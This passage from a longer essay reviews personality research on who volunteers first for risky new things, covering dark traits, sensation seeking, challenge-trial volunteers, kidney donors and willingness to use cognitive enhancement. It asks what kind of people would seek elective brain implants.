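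Van de Wardt and colleagues went well beyond students, surveying 11,610 people in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland. People low in honesty-humility were more likely to have thought about running, to feel qualified, to say that someone had asked them to run, and to say that they had run. The differences between the two ends of the scale look dramatic. After adjusting for age, sex, income and other characteristics, they estimated these probabilities:

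| | Lowest honesty-humility | Highest honesty-humility |
|---|---|---|
| Thought about running | 38% | 13% |
| Felt qualified to run | 65% | 29% |
| Had been asked to run | 14% | 6% |
| Had run | 21% | 2% |

Very few people are at either end, though. People at the 75th percentile in honesty-humility were 6 percentage points less likely to have thought about running than people at the 25th, and 3 points less likely to have run.

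The last row may also be unreliable. In the whole sample, 773 respondents, or about one in fifteen, said they had run for office, which seems high even allowing for small local councils. People who score low on honesty may be more willing to claim a candidacy that never happened, which would produce a correlation even if honesty had no effect on who runs. The results for thinking about office and feeling qualified are less prone to this problem because respondents have less to gain from lying about those.

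In a 2019 study by Gijs Schumacher and Ingo Zettler, however, candidates for the Danish parliament reported higher honesty-humility than the general population. Danish parties may have screened out dishonest people, or the candidates may have described themselves as they wanted voters to see them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't follow the same people from first interest to candidacy. Among Americans, both narcissism and empathy are associated with running for office, so narcissistic people and empathetic people could easily both be more common among candidates than in the general population.

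Swedish conscription data avoid the problem of flattering answers. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, used assessments that the army had made of young men, usually long before any of them stood for office. The army tested each man's cognitive ability, and a psychologist interviewed him to judge his potential as a leader. Elected politicians had scored higher than the population on both measures, and higher than their own brothers, so a privileged upbringing doesn't explain the result. They also came from a wide range of social backgrounds. Self-selection and selection by parties had together favored two traits that voters care about.

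But neither test was designed to measure honesty, and Anna might do well on both. The Swedish result is good evidence against the general idea that only the worst people seek power, but weak evidence about dark traits.

### How the post changes the applicants

Two studies of cheating suggest that the same kind of job can attract dishonest people in one country and honest people in another. In India, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked university students to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, paying more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular report was false, but an honest student would average a total of 147 and exceed about 173 only once in a hundred attempts, so the number of very high totals showed that some students had cheated. Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want a government job.

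Hanna and Wang then gave the dice task to government nurses, and those who appeared to cheat were also more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. Cheating on the task therefore seems to predict dishonesty outside the laboratory. Choosing the most able applicants wouldn't have screened out cheaters, because ability had little connection with cheating.

Sebastian Barfort and colleagues ran a similar study in Denmark, where corruption is very rare. Students guessed the result of a die roll, saw the result and then reported what they had guessed, earning more if they reported a correct guess. The honest students wanted to work for the state. Those who cheated more cared more about money and preferred the private sector, which paid better. Barfort and colleagues calculated that raising public salaries would attract more dishonest applicants, which counts against the common view that better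 pay keeps officials honest.

The natural explanation is that officials could expect opportunities for bribes in India but not in Denmark, which gave people willing to take bribes an extra reason to apply in India. However, the two countries differ in many other ways, including the prestige and security of government jobs. Russia also doesn't fit a simple rule that corruption attracts dishonest applicants. Jordan Gans-Morse and colleagues reported in 2021 that Russian students who wanted public-sector careers cheated less than their classmates, despite widespread corruption in the Russian state.

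Self-selection seems to have no fixed direction. The same traits can draw people towards a position or away from it, depending on what the institution pays, permits and punishes. The terms on which an implant is offered are therefore at least as important as the device. Anna would have strong reason to apply to a clinic that sold an undisclosed advantage over business rivals. She might see little to gain from a public trial that monitored how people used the implant, published the results and paid only expenses.

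### The prison advertisement

Changing a few words in an advertisement can separate the effect of an offer from other influences better than comparing countries can. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues had students play guards and prisoners in a mock prison. They stopped it after six days because guards were humiliating prisoners, and Zimbardo took this as proof that a bad situation can make ordinary people cruel. In 2007, Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland asked whether the volunteers had been ordinary people before the experiment began.

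Carnahan and McFarland placed newspaper advertisements for students at several American universities. One closely copied the original advertisement for the Stanford prison experiment and invited men to take part in "a psychological study of prison life". The other was identical except that it left out "of prison life". They then gave personality tests to the men who replied, about ninety in all. Those who had answered the prison advertisement scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and the desire for some groups to dominate others, and lower on empathy and altruism.

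Craig Haney and Zimbardo replied in 2009 that they had tested their volunteers in 1971, chosen men who seemed normal, and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. The two groups had similar scores beforehand, so they argued that personality couldn't explain why the guards behaved so differently from the prisoners. McFarland and Carnahan answered that a situation first affects who enters it. Random assignment divided the volunteers fairly, but all of them came from the group that found a prison study appealing, so it can't show that a random sample of young men would have been equally cruel.

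Both sides have a point, because they address different questions. Haney and Zimbardo's design can explain the difference between guards and prisoners, while the advertisements show how volunteers for such a study might differ from other students. But the 2007 study was small, and Carnahan and McFarland never put their volunteers in a mock prison to see whether they would abuse anyone. After the photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib in 2004, the word "prison" may also have attracted a different kind of student than it did in 1971.

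The method would be easy to apply to implants. A clinic could advertise the same device in two ways, as an edge over the competition and as a chance to help researchers test a new technology, and give both groups of applicants the same anonymous questionnaires before anyone had surgery. A large difference between the groups' answers would mean that the clinic could change what kind of people became its first users just by rewriting its advertisement.

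## Sensation seeking and who volunteers for risky new things

The ten volunteers will almost certainly be more tolerant of risk than the average adult, however the clinic words its advertisement. That would be worrying if people who accept danger also tended to be callous or to want power. We have some evidence on this from early buyers of technology, volunteers for medical experiments and people who give a kidney to a stranger.

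### Thrills, risk, impulse and fear

The psychologist Marvin Zuckerman, who developed the idea of sensation seeking, divided this desire for new and intense experiences into four components. A short questionnaire in *Individual Differences in Brain Responses* has a statement that fits each:

- Thrill and adventure seeking: "I like to do frightening things."
- Experience seeking: "I like to explore strange places."
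- Disinhibition: "I like new and exciting experiences even if this breaks rules."
- Boredom susceptibility: "I prefer exciting and unpredictable friends."

Only the statement on disinhibition mentions breaking rules, so someone who likes mountains, foreign cities and lively company could get a fairly high total without ever wronging anyone.

Sensation seeking is easy to confuse with risk tolerance, impulsivity and fearlessness, but a person can have any one of these traits without the others. A woman who skydives every month for the thrill is a sensation seeker, even if she books her jumps weeks ahead, is terrified at the door of the plane, and keeps her savings in an insured account. A farmer who plants half his land with an untested crop is risk tolerant, even if he spent the winter doing the sums, still lies awake worrying, and eats the same breakfast every day. A man who takes out a car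 loan ten minutes after entering the showroom is impulsive, even if new places make him uneasy and he would have refused the loan had he stopped to think about the risk. A steeplejack who feels nothing at sixty metres is fearless, even if she always clips on her harness because she knows what a fall would do, and spends her evenings on jigsaw puzzles.

Each of them would respond differently to the clinic's offer. The farmer might accept if the expected gain looked large enough. The skydiver would be asleep during the operation, so its danger wouldn't thrill her, but she might be curious about how it feels to have a device in her brain. The impulsive man might sign up first, then quit before anyone else during the months of tests and consent forms. Fear wouldn't stop the steeplejack, but she would have no particular reason to volunteer.

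Researchers often combine several of these traits in one score. Some psychopathy questionnaires measure boldness and impulsiveness, so a volunteer can score above average without being especially callous.

### The first people to buy new technology

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers called the first 2.5% of people to take up a new product or practice "innovators". He described them as venturesome, comfortable with uncertainty, able to understand technical matters and rich enough to absorb a loss, though their neighbours don't always respect them. Rogers set the 2.5% by definition, drawing a bell curve of when people adopt something and cutting it two standard deviations before the average. In the clinic's city of a million, there would be 25,000 innovators, so even they would be a much less select group than the ten volunteers.

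Pew Research Center used a much broader category. Based on six questions about new and familiar technology, it classed 28% of American adults as strongly preferring to try new products early. This group included a third of people with higher openness to experience and a quarter of those with lower openness. It also included 31% of extraverts and 24% of introverts. If each trait split the respondents in half, either gap would amount to a correlation of slightly less than 0.1.

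Extraversion also predicted the intention to lead among the Singapore students, at 0.43. If extraversion were the only link between wanting to lead and wanting the newest gadget, the two would correlate at about 0.43 × 0.08, or 0.03. Money seems to matter at least as much as personality, since 39% of adults with family incomes of $150,000 or more were keen early adopters.

Pew asked similar questions about food to see whether people who like new technology also like new foods. Strong early adopters of food made up 37% of adults. If the two preferences were unrelated, about 10% of adults would be strong early adopters of both, but the actual figure was 16%. Some people seem to like new things in general, although trying a new phone or food involves very little danger.

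Sensation seeking may not even predict who uses a gadget. *Smart Sport Watch Usage* (2024) compared users and non-users of sports watches among 315 people in Israel, most of them students. The two groups didn't differ reliably in overall sensation seeking, and users scored 0.31 SD lower on disinhibition. The groups differed more clearly in their attitudes to technology, with users scoring about half an SD higher on innovativeness and half an SD lower on distrust. A sports watch is a poor test, though, because it offers little to someone who wants thrills.

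Dark personality traits seem to relate differently to views of new technology. In a late 2021 survey of 396 American workers, more narcissistic people tended to see new technology as more useful, and those higher in psychopathy tended to see it as less useful. Machiavellianism made no clear difference. Narcissism and psychopathy each accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the workers' answers. More than a third of the sample skipped the second questionnaire, and the researchers filled in the missing answers statistically. Someone who finds new technology useful also won't necessarily be among the first to buy it, let alone have it implanted.

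### People who stimulate their own brains

Some healthy people already try to improve their brains without a doctor's help. Since 2011, hobbyists hoping to improve their concentration or memory have built or bought devices that pass a weak electric current through the scalp, a technique called transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS). *Non-invasive brain stimulation and neuroenhancement* describes three surveys of home users, all of which found that most were men and most lived in North America. In the two earlier surveys, the typical user was in his twenties or thirties.

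Anna Wexler, a bioethicist who has surveyed and interviewed home users of brain stimulation, writes in *The Social Context of “Do-It-Yourself” Brain Stimulation* that the practice was still a subculture five years after it began, although some people had predicted it would spread widely. Many of the users she had interviewed had stopped within a few years. An implant is harder to give up than a home device because removing it may require another operation, which might deter some of the merely curious.

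Home users don't seem especially reckless. An earlier survey by Anita Jwa, which *tDCS for Memory Enhancement* summarises, found that they knew the basic safety rules, read scientific papers and worried about damaging their brains by placing the electrodes wrongly. The users in *Stakeholder perspectives on non-invasive brain stimulation* thought the risk of side effects was low compared with medication, but they wanted stricter regulation and disapproved of devices from unknown suppliers. However, Jwa relied on people who were willing to respond, and careless users may be less likely to do so. Safety habits are also weak evidence of whether a person wants power, because a Machiavellian user would have good reason to place the electrodes correctly too.

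### Paid volunteers for drug trials

Phase 1 trials are the first tests of a new drug's safety in humans, and most use paid healthy volunteers. These volunteers accept physical risk with no prospect of medical benefit, so they resemble elective implant users more closely than gadget buyers do.

*Personality vulnerabilities and adverse event reporting in phase 1 clinical studies* (Skommer, Gunesh and Polasek, 2024) argues that volunteers for these studies differ from the general population. In the research it cites, volunteers tend to be less neurotic and more extraverted, open to experience and disinhibited. They also tend to score higher on psychoticism, the psychologist Hans Eysenck's term for a mixture of coldness, aggressiveness and nonconformity (a high score doesn't mean that a person is psychotic). In one cited study, people who agreed to a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor inserts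 a needle into the lower back to draw spinal fluid, were more impulsive than those who refused.

Psychoticism overlaps with psychopathy, so this somewhat supports the worry about early volunteers. But Skommer and colleagues wrote a short commentary based partly on their own experience of running trials. It gives no sample sizes or effect sizes for the differences, so the link with coldness could be strong or trivial.

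Less neurotic volunteers seem to report fewer side effects, either because they overlook some or because more neurotic people report too many. If the first implant users were unusually low in neuroticism, their reports could make the device seem safer than later patients and customers would find it.

People may volunteer for the money rather than because of their personality. *How to Optimize Healthy Volunteer Screening and Enrolment in Clinical Trials* (Krohmer, König and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 196 people in Germany, nearly all of whom had already taken part in trials. Pay was at least somewhat important to 87% of them, compared with 75% for helping research and 68% for a free medical examination.

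Among the volunteers, 62% were willing to join a trial of a drug that nobody had taken before, but only 42% would join a trial of a drug that affects the brain, the lowest figure for any type of drug. Even people who regularly accept medical risks for money may therefore be reluctant to have a brain implant.

American phase 1 volunteers have more obvious financial reasons. Fisher, McManus and colleagues (2018) interviewed 178 of them for *Healthy volunteers' perceptions of risk in US Phase I clinical trials*. Of these, 46% had household incomes below $25,000, 41% were unemployed or retired, and half had taken part in at least five trials. Most (118) considered phase 1 trials in general to be of medium risk or worse, yet 97 felt personally safe from harm. Someone who doesn't believe the risk applies to him can enter a hazardous trial without being especially tolerant of risk.

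*Picking and Choosing Among Phase I Trials* (Fisher, Monahan and Walker, 2019) reports that the same 178 people said they compared trials by side effects, procedures, pay and how much they trusted the clinic. They seem to have been weighing risks and benefits more than looking for a thrill.

### Willingness to have one's brain stimulated

Lolansen, Howard and colleagues (2025) tested sensation seeking more directly in *The role of individual differences and attitude in willingness to participate*. They asked 209 people in Britain, with an average age of 56, how likely they would be to accept an invitation to a study using transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which researchers hold a coil against the head and use magnetic pulses to change brain activity. The technique needs no surgery, and serious side effects such as seizures are very rare.

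Sensation seeking did not predict willingness. People 1 SD higher in sensation seeking were about a tenth of an SD less willing (standardised coefficient −0.11), a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance. The strongest predictor by far was whether people thought the technique was safe, painless and not very invasive (0.60). More conscientious people were slightly less willing (−0.15), possibly because the survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they were staying at home.

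The coefficient for sensation seeking holds people's opinion of the technique constant, so it could miss an effect if sensation seekers found the technique less alarming. Lolansen and colleagues checked this and found only a weak, unreliable link of 0.10 between sensation seeking and opinion of the technique. Adding this indirect effect (0.10 × 0.60) to the direct one gives a total of about −0.05, which is practically zero. But their scale combined sensation seeking with impulsivity and risk taking, so the study couldn't separate the effects of these traits.

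Some of the earlier studies that Lolansen and colleagues list did find a link. In one, research volunteers scored higher on sensation seeking than people who didn't volunteer. In another, sensation seekers were more willing to take part when they considered the study exciting. Magnetic stimulation, which involves sitting still with a coil against one's head, may not excite them enough, whereas an untried brain implant might. A null result for magnetic stimulation is therefore weak evidence about implants.

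### Offering to be infected

The strongest evidence against the worry comes from people who offered to catch COVID-19. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, usually to test a vaccine faster than by waiting for natural infections. In spring 2020, when there was no vaccine and nobody knew the long-term effects of infection, an advocacy group called 1Day Sooner began collecting names of people willing to take part. *Characterizing altruistic motivation in potential volunteers for SARS-CoV-2 challenge trials* (Marsh, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,911 of them and compared them with 999 people from a commercial survey panel meant to resemble the American population.

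Each volunteer picked three of ten listed reasons for coming forward. Of the volunteers, 96% picked helping others and potentially saving lives, 79% picked contributing to medicine, and only 4% picked the money.

People can easily claim good motives, so Marsh and colleagues also asked both groups about their past actions and gave them questionnaires on personality and risk taking. The personality and risk scores below are adjusted for age, sex, education, income and country. Each row has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a row.

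| | Challenge volunteers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Had given blood | 75.5% | 62.5% |
| Had given significant sums to charity | 75.3% | 50.3% |
| Had joined a bone marrow register | 35.5% | 14.7% |
| Had registered to donate organs after death | 85.8% | 47.4% |
| Honesty-humility | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Emotionality | −0.90 | −0.60 |
| Taking ethical risks | 1.46 | 2.34 |
| Gambling | 1.40 | 2.34 |
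| Taking health and safety risks | 2.43 | 2.94 |
| Taking social risks | 2.59 | 2.14 |

The gap in honesty-humility is large, at roughly 0.9 SD. Marsh and colleagues didn't use a dark triad questionnaire, so this is their closest measure of dark traits. But low honesty-humility overlaps with what the dark traits have in common, so a group this far above average is unlikely to be full of manipulators.

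People who were willing to catch a dangerous new disease said they were less likely than others to gamble, act unethically or take everyday risks with their health. They were more willing to take risks in recreation and in social situations, such as challenging authority. Their lower emotionality suggests that they were also less fearful or anxious. A single score for risk tolerance would have hidden these differences. If these volunteers resemble any of the four people above, it is perhaps the steeplejack, though they have a better reason for taking the risk.

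The comparison group is the weakest part of the study. Nearly 10% of its members said they had donated a kidney or part of their liver, which is implausible because fewer than one person in 100,000 does so. Marsh and colleagues concluded that the answers to that question may be unreliable, but careless answers probably affected the other questions too. People who click at random tend to score near the middle of every scale, which would make the comparison group look less honest and more fond of gambling than it was.

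A rough calculation suggests careless responding can't explain the whole gap. If careless respondents answered yes to the donation question half the time, they made up about a fifth of the comparison group. Even if carelessness lowered their honesty-humility scores by 2 SD, the group's average would fall by only 0.4 SD.

The volunteers may also have described themselves too favorably. They had signed up with a group campaigning for challenge trials when critics doubted that anyone could volunteer for good reasons. Marsh and colleagues reply that people trying to look good would have claimed every desirable trait, whereas honesty-humility stood out after controlling for the other traits. But without those controls, the volunteers also scored higher on agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness, which weakens this argument. Their record of blood donation and organ donor registration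 is better evidence, although it is also self-reported.

None of the volunteers had been infected when they answered. Only a quarter of the people Marsh and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and some who did might have backed out of a real trial.

Another study from the pandemic found similar motives. Russo, Bani and colleagues (2022), in *Why not?*, surveyed 320 Italians who had joined a register for clinical trials, including a COVID-19 vaccine trial. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated altruistic motives at 4.34 on average and self-interested ones at 1.77.

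### Giving a kidney to a stranger

People who give a kidney to a stranger go further than the challenge volunteers, because they have actually had the operation. They have surgery while healthy, gain nothing medically, and face a small risk of serious harm. In that respect, they are the closest group of volunteers to people having elective implants.

Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, compared 61 such donors with 58 people of similar age, sex, race and education. The donors scored lower on psychopathy, most clearly on meanness and callousness. They weren't reliably less bold or less disinhibited. They actually scored slightly higher on boldness, though a difference of that size could be chance in a sample this small.

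Amormino and colleagues had also expected the donors to care less about power, meaning status and control over people and resources, but they found no difference. So the donors seem less callous than other people but no less interested in power. That fits the earlier distinction between wanting power and wanting it at other people's expense.

One result supports the worry about sensation seekers. Across donors and non-donors, people with higher psychopathy scores on one of the two questionnaires valued stimulation (excitement and novelty) more. That questionnaire counts boldness as part of psychopathy, which may explain some of the link. Even so, an implant that appealed mainly to people who want excitement might also attract users with somewhat higher psychopathy scores.

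Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, studied a wider range of people who had taken risks or made sacrifices for others. Their 347 altruists included 132 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, 27 who had won medals for risking their lives in rescues, and 53 humanitarian aid workers. Five of the six groups scored higher on honesty-humility than 207 ordinary adults, and the exception was a group of only 12 liver donors. On every other trait, including risk taking and psychopathy, at most four of the groups differed from the ordinary adults.

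They also checked the result against thousands of samples drawn from a separate set of 347,192 people who had taken the same personality test. Honesty-humility was again the only one of the six broad traits that clearly distinguished the altruists. This makes the similar finding about challenge volunteers more credible, since it doesn't depend on a careless survey panel.

Rhoads and colleagues then measured how quickly people's generosity falls as the other person becomes more distant. They asked participants to imagine the 100 people closest to them, from a best friend at number 1 to a bare acquaintance at number 100, and to choose between keeping money and giving it up for someone on the list. The amount a person will give up, v, usually follows the formula

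v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

where V₀ is the starting amount, N is the other person's place on the list and k is how steeply generosity declines. Suppose V₀ is $80. With k at 0.06, someone would give up about $11 for person 100. With k at 0.015, the figure would be $32. The kidney donors' k was roughly a quarter of the comparison group's, so a difference of this kind is realistic, although the estimate is imprecise.

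Transplant centres screen donors psychologically, which probably removes some callous or unstable applicants and may partly explain the donors' low psychopathy scores. The challenge volunteers had not been screened this way, so they are better evidence about who comes forward.

Rhoads and colleagues also asked two groups of about 200 American adults what traits they thought such altruists would have, and neither group predicted the actual pattern. Intuitions about what kind of person would accept the danger of a brain implant may be just as unreliable.

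### What the risk is taken for

A volunteer's risk tolerance alone isn't evidence of good or bad character, since honest and considerate people also accept serious risks to their bodies. People enter phase 1 trials largely for money, and some of them may be colder than average, while people who offered to be infected with COVID-19 or donated a kidney did so mainly to help others.

Who volunteers plausibly depends more on the reason for taking a risk than on the size of the risk. Helping others would attract one kind of person, pay another, and status or a private advantage perhaps a third. But the groups studied also differ in nationality, income and how researchers found them, and no study appears to have offered the same risk for different reasons and compared the volunteers' personalities.

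Lolansen and colleagues described magnetic stimulation to half their participants as a way to understand the brain and to the other half as a possible treatment for illness. The description made no difference to participants' willingness to undergo it. However, both descriptions were about benefits to science or patients, and neither involved money or prestige.

Emary, te Water Naude and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-methods study assessing the acceptability and feasibility of Human Challenge Studies*, surveyed 349 people who had volunteered for the first human trial of the Oxford COVID-19 vaccine. 38% said they would still have taken part if it had meant being infected and isolated. The 26% who would have accepted infection "only with significant financial compensation" were more likely to be under 35, single and childless. This suggests that pay can change who volunteers for the same danger,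 at least in age and family situation, though the study didn't measure personality.

A healthy person who buys an implant to get ahead isn't helping any patient and has to pay for the operation. The challenge volunteers and the people who enter drug trials for money are therefore not a very good guide to who the first customers will be.

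## Personality and the willingness to enhance one's own mind

Studies of students who want to lead and people who volunteer to be infected with a virus provide only indirect evidence about who would go to an enhancement clinic. A few researchers have gathered more direct evidence by asking healthy people whether they would enhance their own minds and giving them personality questionnaires.

### Two studies in Graz

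The newest results come from Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026), in *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*. They brought 203 people, most of them young and well educated, to a laboratory at the University of Graz in Austria. Each participant read short descriptions of seven ways to improve one's thinking and rated how much they agreed that they would use each one, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The descriptions presented every method as effective, though most currently aren't.

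Three of the methods were kinds of training, such as memory exercises. The other four were drugs, weak electrical stimulation of the brain, gene editing and an implanted brain-machine interface (another name for a BCI). Grinschgl and colleagues call these four passive because they require little effort from the user. People much preferred training, which averaged 4.41, to the passive methods, at 2.85. The implant came last, at 2.31.

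A second sample of 197 people rated the implant 2.43 on average, and 45 of them (23%) at least leaned towards having one. That is a surprisingly large minority for brain surgery without medical need, probably because people risk little by saying yes on a questionnaire.

In the first sample, willingness to use the passive methods correlated at 0.20 with Machiavellianism and at 0.18 with narcissism. The correlation with psychopathy was 0.09, which could easily be chance in a sample of this size. None of these correlations is large. For example, the average participant scored 2.8 on the 1-to-9 Machiavellianism scale, and someone 1 SD more willing than average would be expected to score about 3.0.

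Interest in science fiction predicted willingness better than any dark trait did, with correlations of 0.31 in the first sample and 0.30 in the second. Grinschgl and colleagues didn't measure dark traits in the second sample, but they did measure novelty seeking, which is closely related to sensation seeking. Novelty seeking was almost unrelated to willingness (0.08), and sensation seeking likewise didn't predict who would accept magnetic stimulation in the British study by Lolansen and colleagues.

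The true correlations with dark traits may be somewhat higher than measured. Grinschgl and colleagues used the Dirty Dozen, a questionnaire so short that its answers contain a lot of noise. Correcting for noise in both questionnaires would raise the correlation with Machiavellianism from 0.20 to about 0.27, and with psychopathy from 0.09 to about 0.15. The psychopathy scale was especially noisy, with a reliability of 0.55, so this study is weak evidence that psychopathy makes no difference.

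It's also unclear how well these correlations apply to implants, because they describe average willingness across all four passive methods. Someone who would take a pill before an exam might refuse brain surgery. The implant rating correlated least with the other three.

The low ratings also make the correlation hard to interpret. If most people give the implant a 1, 2 or 3, much of the variation is in how strongly people object to it. A correlation treats the step from 1 to 2 the same as the step from 5 to 6. Manipulative people might therefore just object less strongly than others, and could be no more common among the few who would really sign up. The handful who answered 6 matter most to the clinic, and an average over the whole sample is weak evidence about them.

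Participants in the second sample also explained their answers in their own words. Of 223 answers in favour of a passive method, 47% mentioned better mental abilities, 24% mentioned curiosity or an interest in enhancement, and 21% mentioned a particular use, such as studying for exams. Power over other people was not among the themes found in more than 5% of the answers. This is mildly reassuring, though people who wanted enhancement in order to dominate others would probably not say so on a university questionnaire.

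### Other studies of the same traits

In an earlier online study, *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?*, Grinschgl, Berdnik and colleagues (2023) asked 257 people similar questions and added mind uploading to the passive methods. Willingness correlated at 0.14 with Machiavellianism, 0.13 with narcissism and 0.02 with psychopathy. These results alone were weak evidence for a link with Machiavellianism, since the researchers calculated that the data were slightly more likely if the true correlation was zero. The same calculation for the 2026 study favoured a real correlation by about 11 to 1. Weighting the two samples by size gives average correlations of about 0.17 for Machiavellianism, 0.15 for narcissism and 0.05 for psychopathy.

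In *Super-Men and Wonder-Women* (2022), Schönthaler, Hofer and colleagues asked only about passive methods and found that people higher in any of the three dark traits, including psychopathy, were more willing to use them. Grinschgl and Neubauer worked on all three of these studies, so the evidence about people's own willingness comes largely from one group of researchers and their German-speaking participants.

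Mayor, Daehne and Bianchi (2020), in *The Dark Triad of personality and attitudes toward cognitive enhancement*, found somewhat higher correlations among 326 American employees. But they asked whether enhancement drugs were good for society and belonged in the workplace, not whether the participants would take them.

Laakasuo and colleagues studied how people judge someone who uploads his mind. Their 1,007 participants read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots, which replace his neurons one by one and copy his brain onto a computer. His body falls to the ground, and he wakes up inside the machine. Participants then rated, for instance, whether he had acted morally and whether he deserved punishment. The researchers didn't ask participants about their own willingness either.

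The table gives the plain correlations from the four studies that report their size.

| Study | People | What they judged | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grinschgl and colleagues, 2026 | 203 | Using passive methods themselves | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Grinschgl and colleagues, 2023 | 257 | Using passive methods themselves, including uploading | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
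| Mayor and colleagues | 326 | Enhancement drugs in general | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Laakasuo and colleagues | 1,007 | A scientist who uploads himself | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.15 |

Machiavellianism has the most consistent link to willingness to enhance one's own mind. Psychopathy correlated more strongly with approval of enhancement in general, or for somebody else, than with people's own willingness. Callous people may object to fewer things without wanting an enhancement any more than others do. But Schönthaler and colleagues found a link between psychopathy and people's own willingness, so this explanation is far from certain.

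Approval of the scientist is a particularly poor measure of wanting to be uploaded. A liberal might defend the scientist's right to do something she finds horrifying. A Machiavellian who hoped to become the only uploaded mind would have good reason to want the procedure banned for everyone else.

Some participants may also have been reluctant to condemn anybody. Laakasuo and colleagues asked how acceptable it would be to kill or injure one person to save several others. People who found this more acceptable also approved more of the scientist (0.26) and tended to be more Machiavellian (also 0.26). However, Machiavellianism still predicted approval of the scientist with these answers held constant, so a general tolerance of harm can't account for the whole link.

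Before collecting data, Laakasuo and colleagues registered a statistical model in which psychopathy, not Machiavellianism, would predict approval. Psychopathy did predict it weakly in that model, but the link was no longer significant once they removed another predicted link that the data hadn't supported. They then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, and the new model fitted better. They call this analysis exploratory in the body of the paper, but someone who read only the abstract could easily think they had planned it.

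Exploratory results are less reliable, because researchers who try several models are more likely to find one that fits by luck. The link with Machiavellianism is still fairly credible, since it also appears in the plain correlation and in the other studies. The contrast with psychopathy is not well supported, because the correlations of 0.18 and 0.15 are too close to distinguish even in a sample of 1,007, and the two traits correlated with each other at 0.53. A group of people who strongly approved of uploading would probably be above average on both.

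### What happens when researchers hold other variables constant

Grinschgl and colleagues interpret their results differently. They conclude in their 2026 paper that Machiavellianism and narcissism do not seem to predict willingness to enhance oneself, contrary to the idea that enhancement attracts self-serving people. They base this on a regression that included both traits, sex, conscientiousness, scientific interests and interest in science fiction, and estimated how well each predicted willingness when the others were held constant. Only interest in science fiction was a significant predictor.

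A regression like this is relevant to why people are willing to enhance their own minds, but the plain correlation is still the right number for describing what those people are like.

In the same study, for example, men rated the passive methods 0.38 points higher than women did, but the gap shrank to 0.06 points when the personality traits and interests were held constant. Being male therefore seems to have had little effect of its own, with most of the gap due to other differences between the men and the women, probably including their taste for science fiction. Whatever explains the gap, a clinic that drew its customers from this sample would still have more men among them.

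The same could be true of Machiavellianism. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, 2,000 of whom love science fiction, and that 30% of the fans and 10% of everyone else are highly Machiavellian, or 14% of the town. Suppose also that 10% of the fans and 1% of the others want an implant, and that Machiavellianism doesn't affect anyone's choice. The clinic would then get 200 fans, of whom 60 are highly Machiavellian, and 80 other people, of whom 8 are, so 24% of its customers would be highly Machiavellian. A regression that held interest in science fiction constant would correctly show that Machiavellianism had no effect on willingness, but highly Machiavellian people would still be more common among the clinic's customers than in the town.

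The adjusted result is useful if the clinic wants to change who comes. In the invented town, the clinic could reduce the share of Machiavellian customers by advertising less to science fiction fans. This would work much less well if Machiavellian people wanted implants to outmanoeuvre others, because they would then be keener than their neighbours wherever the clinic advertised.

The regression in the 2026 study is too imprecise to show which of these is closer to the truth. The estimate for Machiavellianism shrank to about 0.11 on the same scale as a correlation, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.29. Grinschgl and colleagues chose their sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20. If the true effect were 0.11, they would get a significant result only about a third of the time. Their failure to find one is therefore weak evidence that Machiavellianism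 has no effect of its own.

The other studies disagree about Machiavellianism. In the 2023 survey, its adjusted estimate was only 0.05. But Mayor and colleagues found that Machiavellianism still predicted a favourable attitude to enhancement drugs after they controlled for narcissism, psychopathy and competitiveness.

A study can also control for too much. In the survey by Schönthaler and colleagues, dark traits added no predictive power once the regression included people's values and some aspects of agreeableness and conscientiousness. But part of being Machiavellian is caring little about other people's interests, which is also part of being disagreeable, so controlling for agreeableness can remove some of the trait being tested.

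The result for values comes closest to measuring the power motive. Psychologists use "self-enhancement values" to mean the importance a person gives to his or her own power and success, which has nothing to do with technology. Schönthaler and colleagues found that people who held these values more strongly were more willing to use passive enhancement methods, even with personality held constant. People who cared more about the welfare of others were less willing.

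This finding gives some direct support to the claim that enhancement appeals to people who want power. But self-enhancement values combine power with achievement, so a surgeon who wants to operate better and a manager who wants to control her staff could get the same score. *Dark Triad traits are associated with self-enhancement and openness-to-change values* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which people with stronger dark traits also tended to hold self-enhancement values more strongly. This overlap helps explain why dark traits stop predicting willingness to enhance when researchers control for values.

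Mayor and colleagues found almost no correlation between competitiveness and attitudes to enhancement drugs (0.02), or between working in a competitive company and those attitudes (0.04). If people wanted enhancement to beat rivals, competitive people should be especially keen on it. In one analysis, people with strong dark traits did view the drugs more favourably if they worked in more competitive workplaces, but that result didn't hold up with a method less sensitive to unusual answers.

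### People who already take drugs to think better

Some healthy people take prescription stimulants because they hope to concentrate better. *Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement in Healthy Individuals* (Maier, Wunderli and colleagues, 2015) compared 25 of these users in Zurich with 39 people who didn't use stimulants. The users took methylphenidate, best known as Ritalin, which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each had taken it at least 25 times, and the average user had been taking it for nearly three years, recently two or three tablets a week. The researchers tested urine and hair samples to check what people had taken, and matched the two groups on age, sex, education and verbal intelligence.

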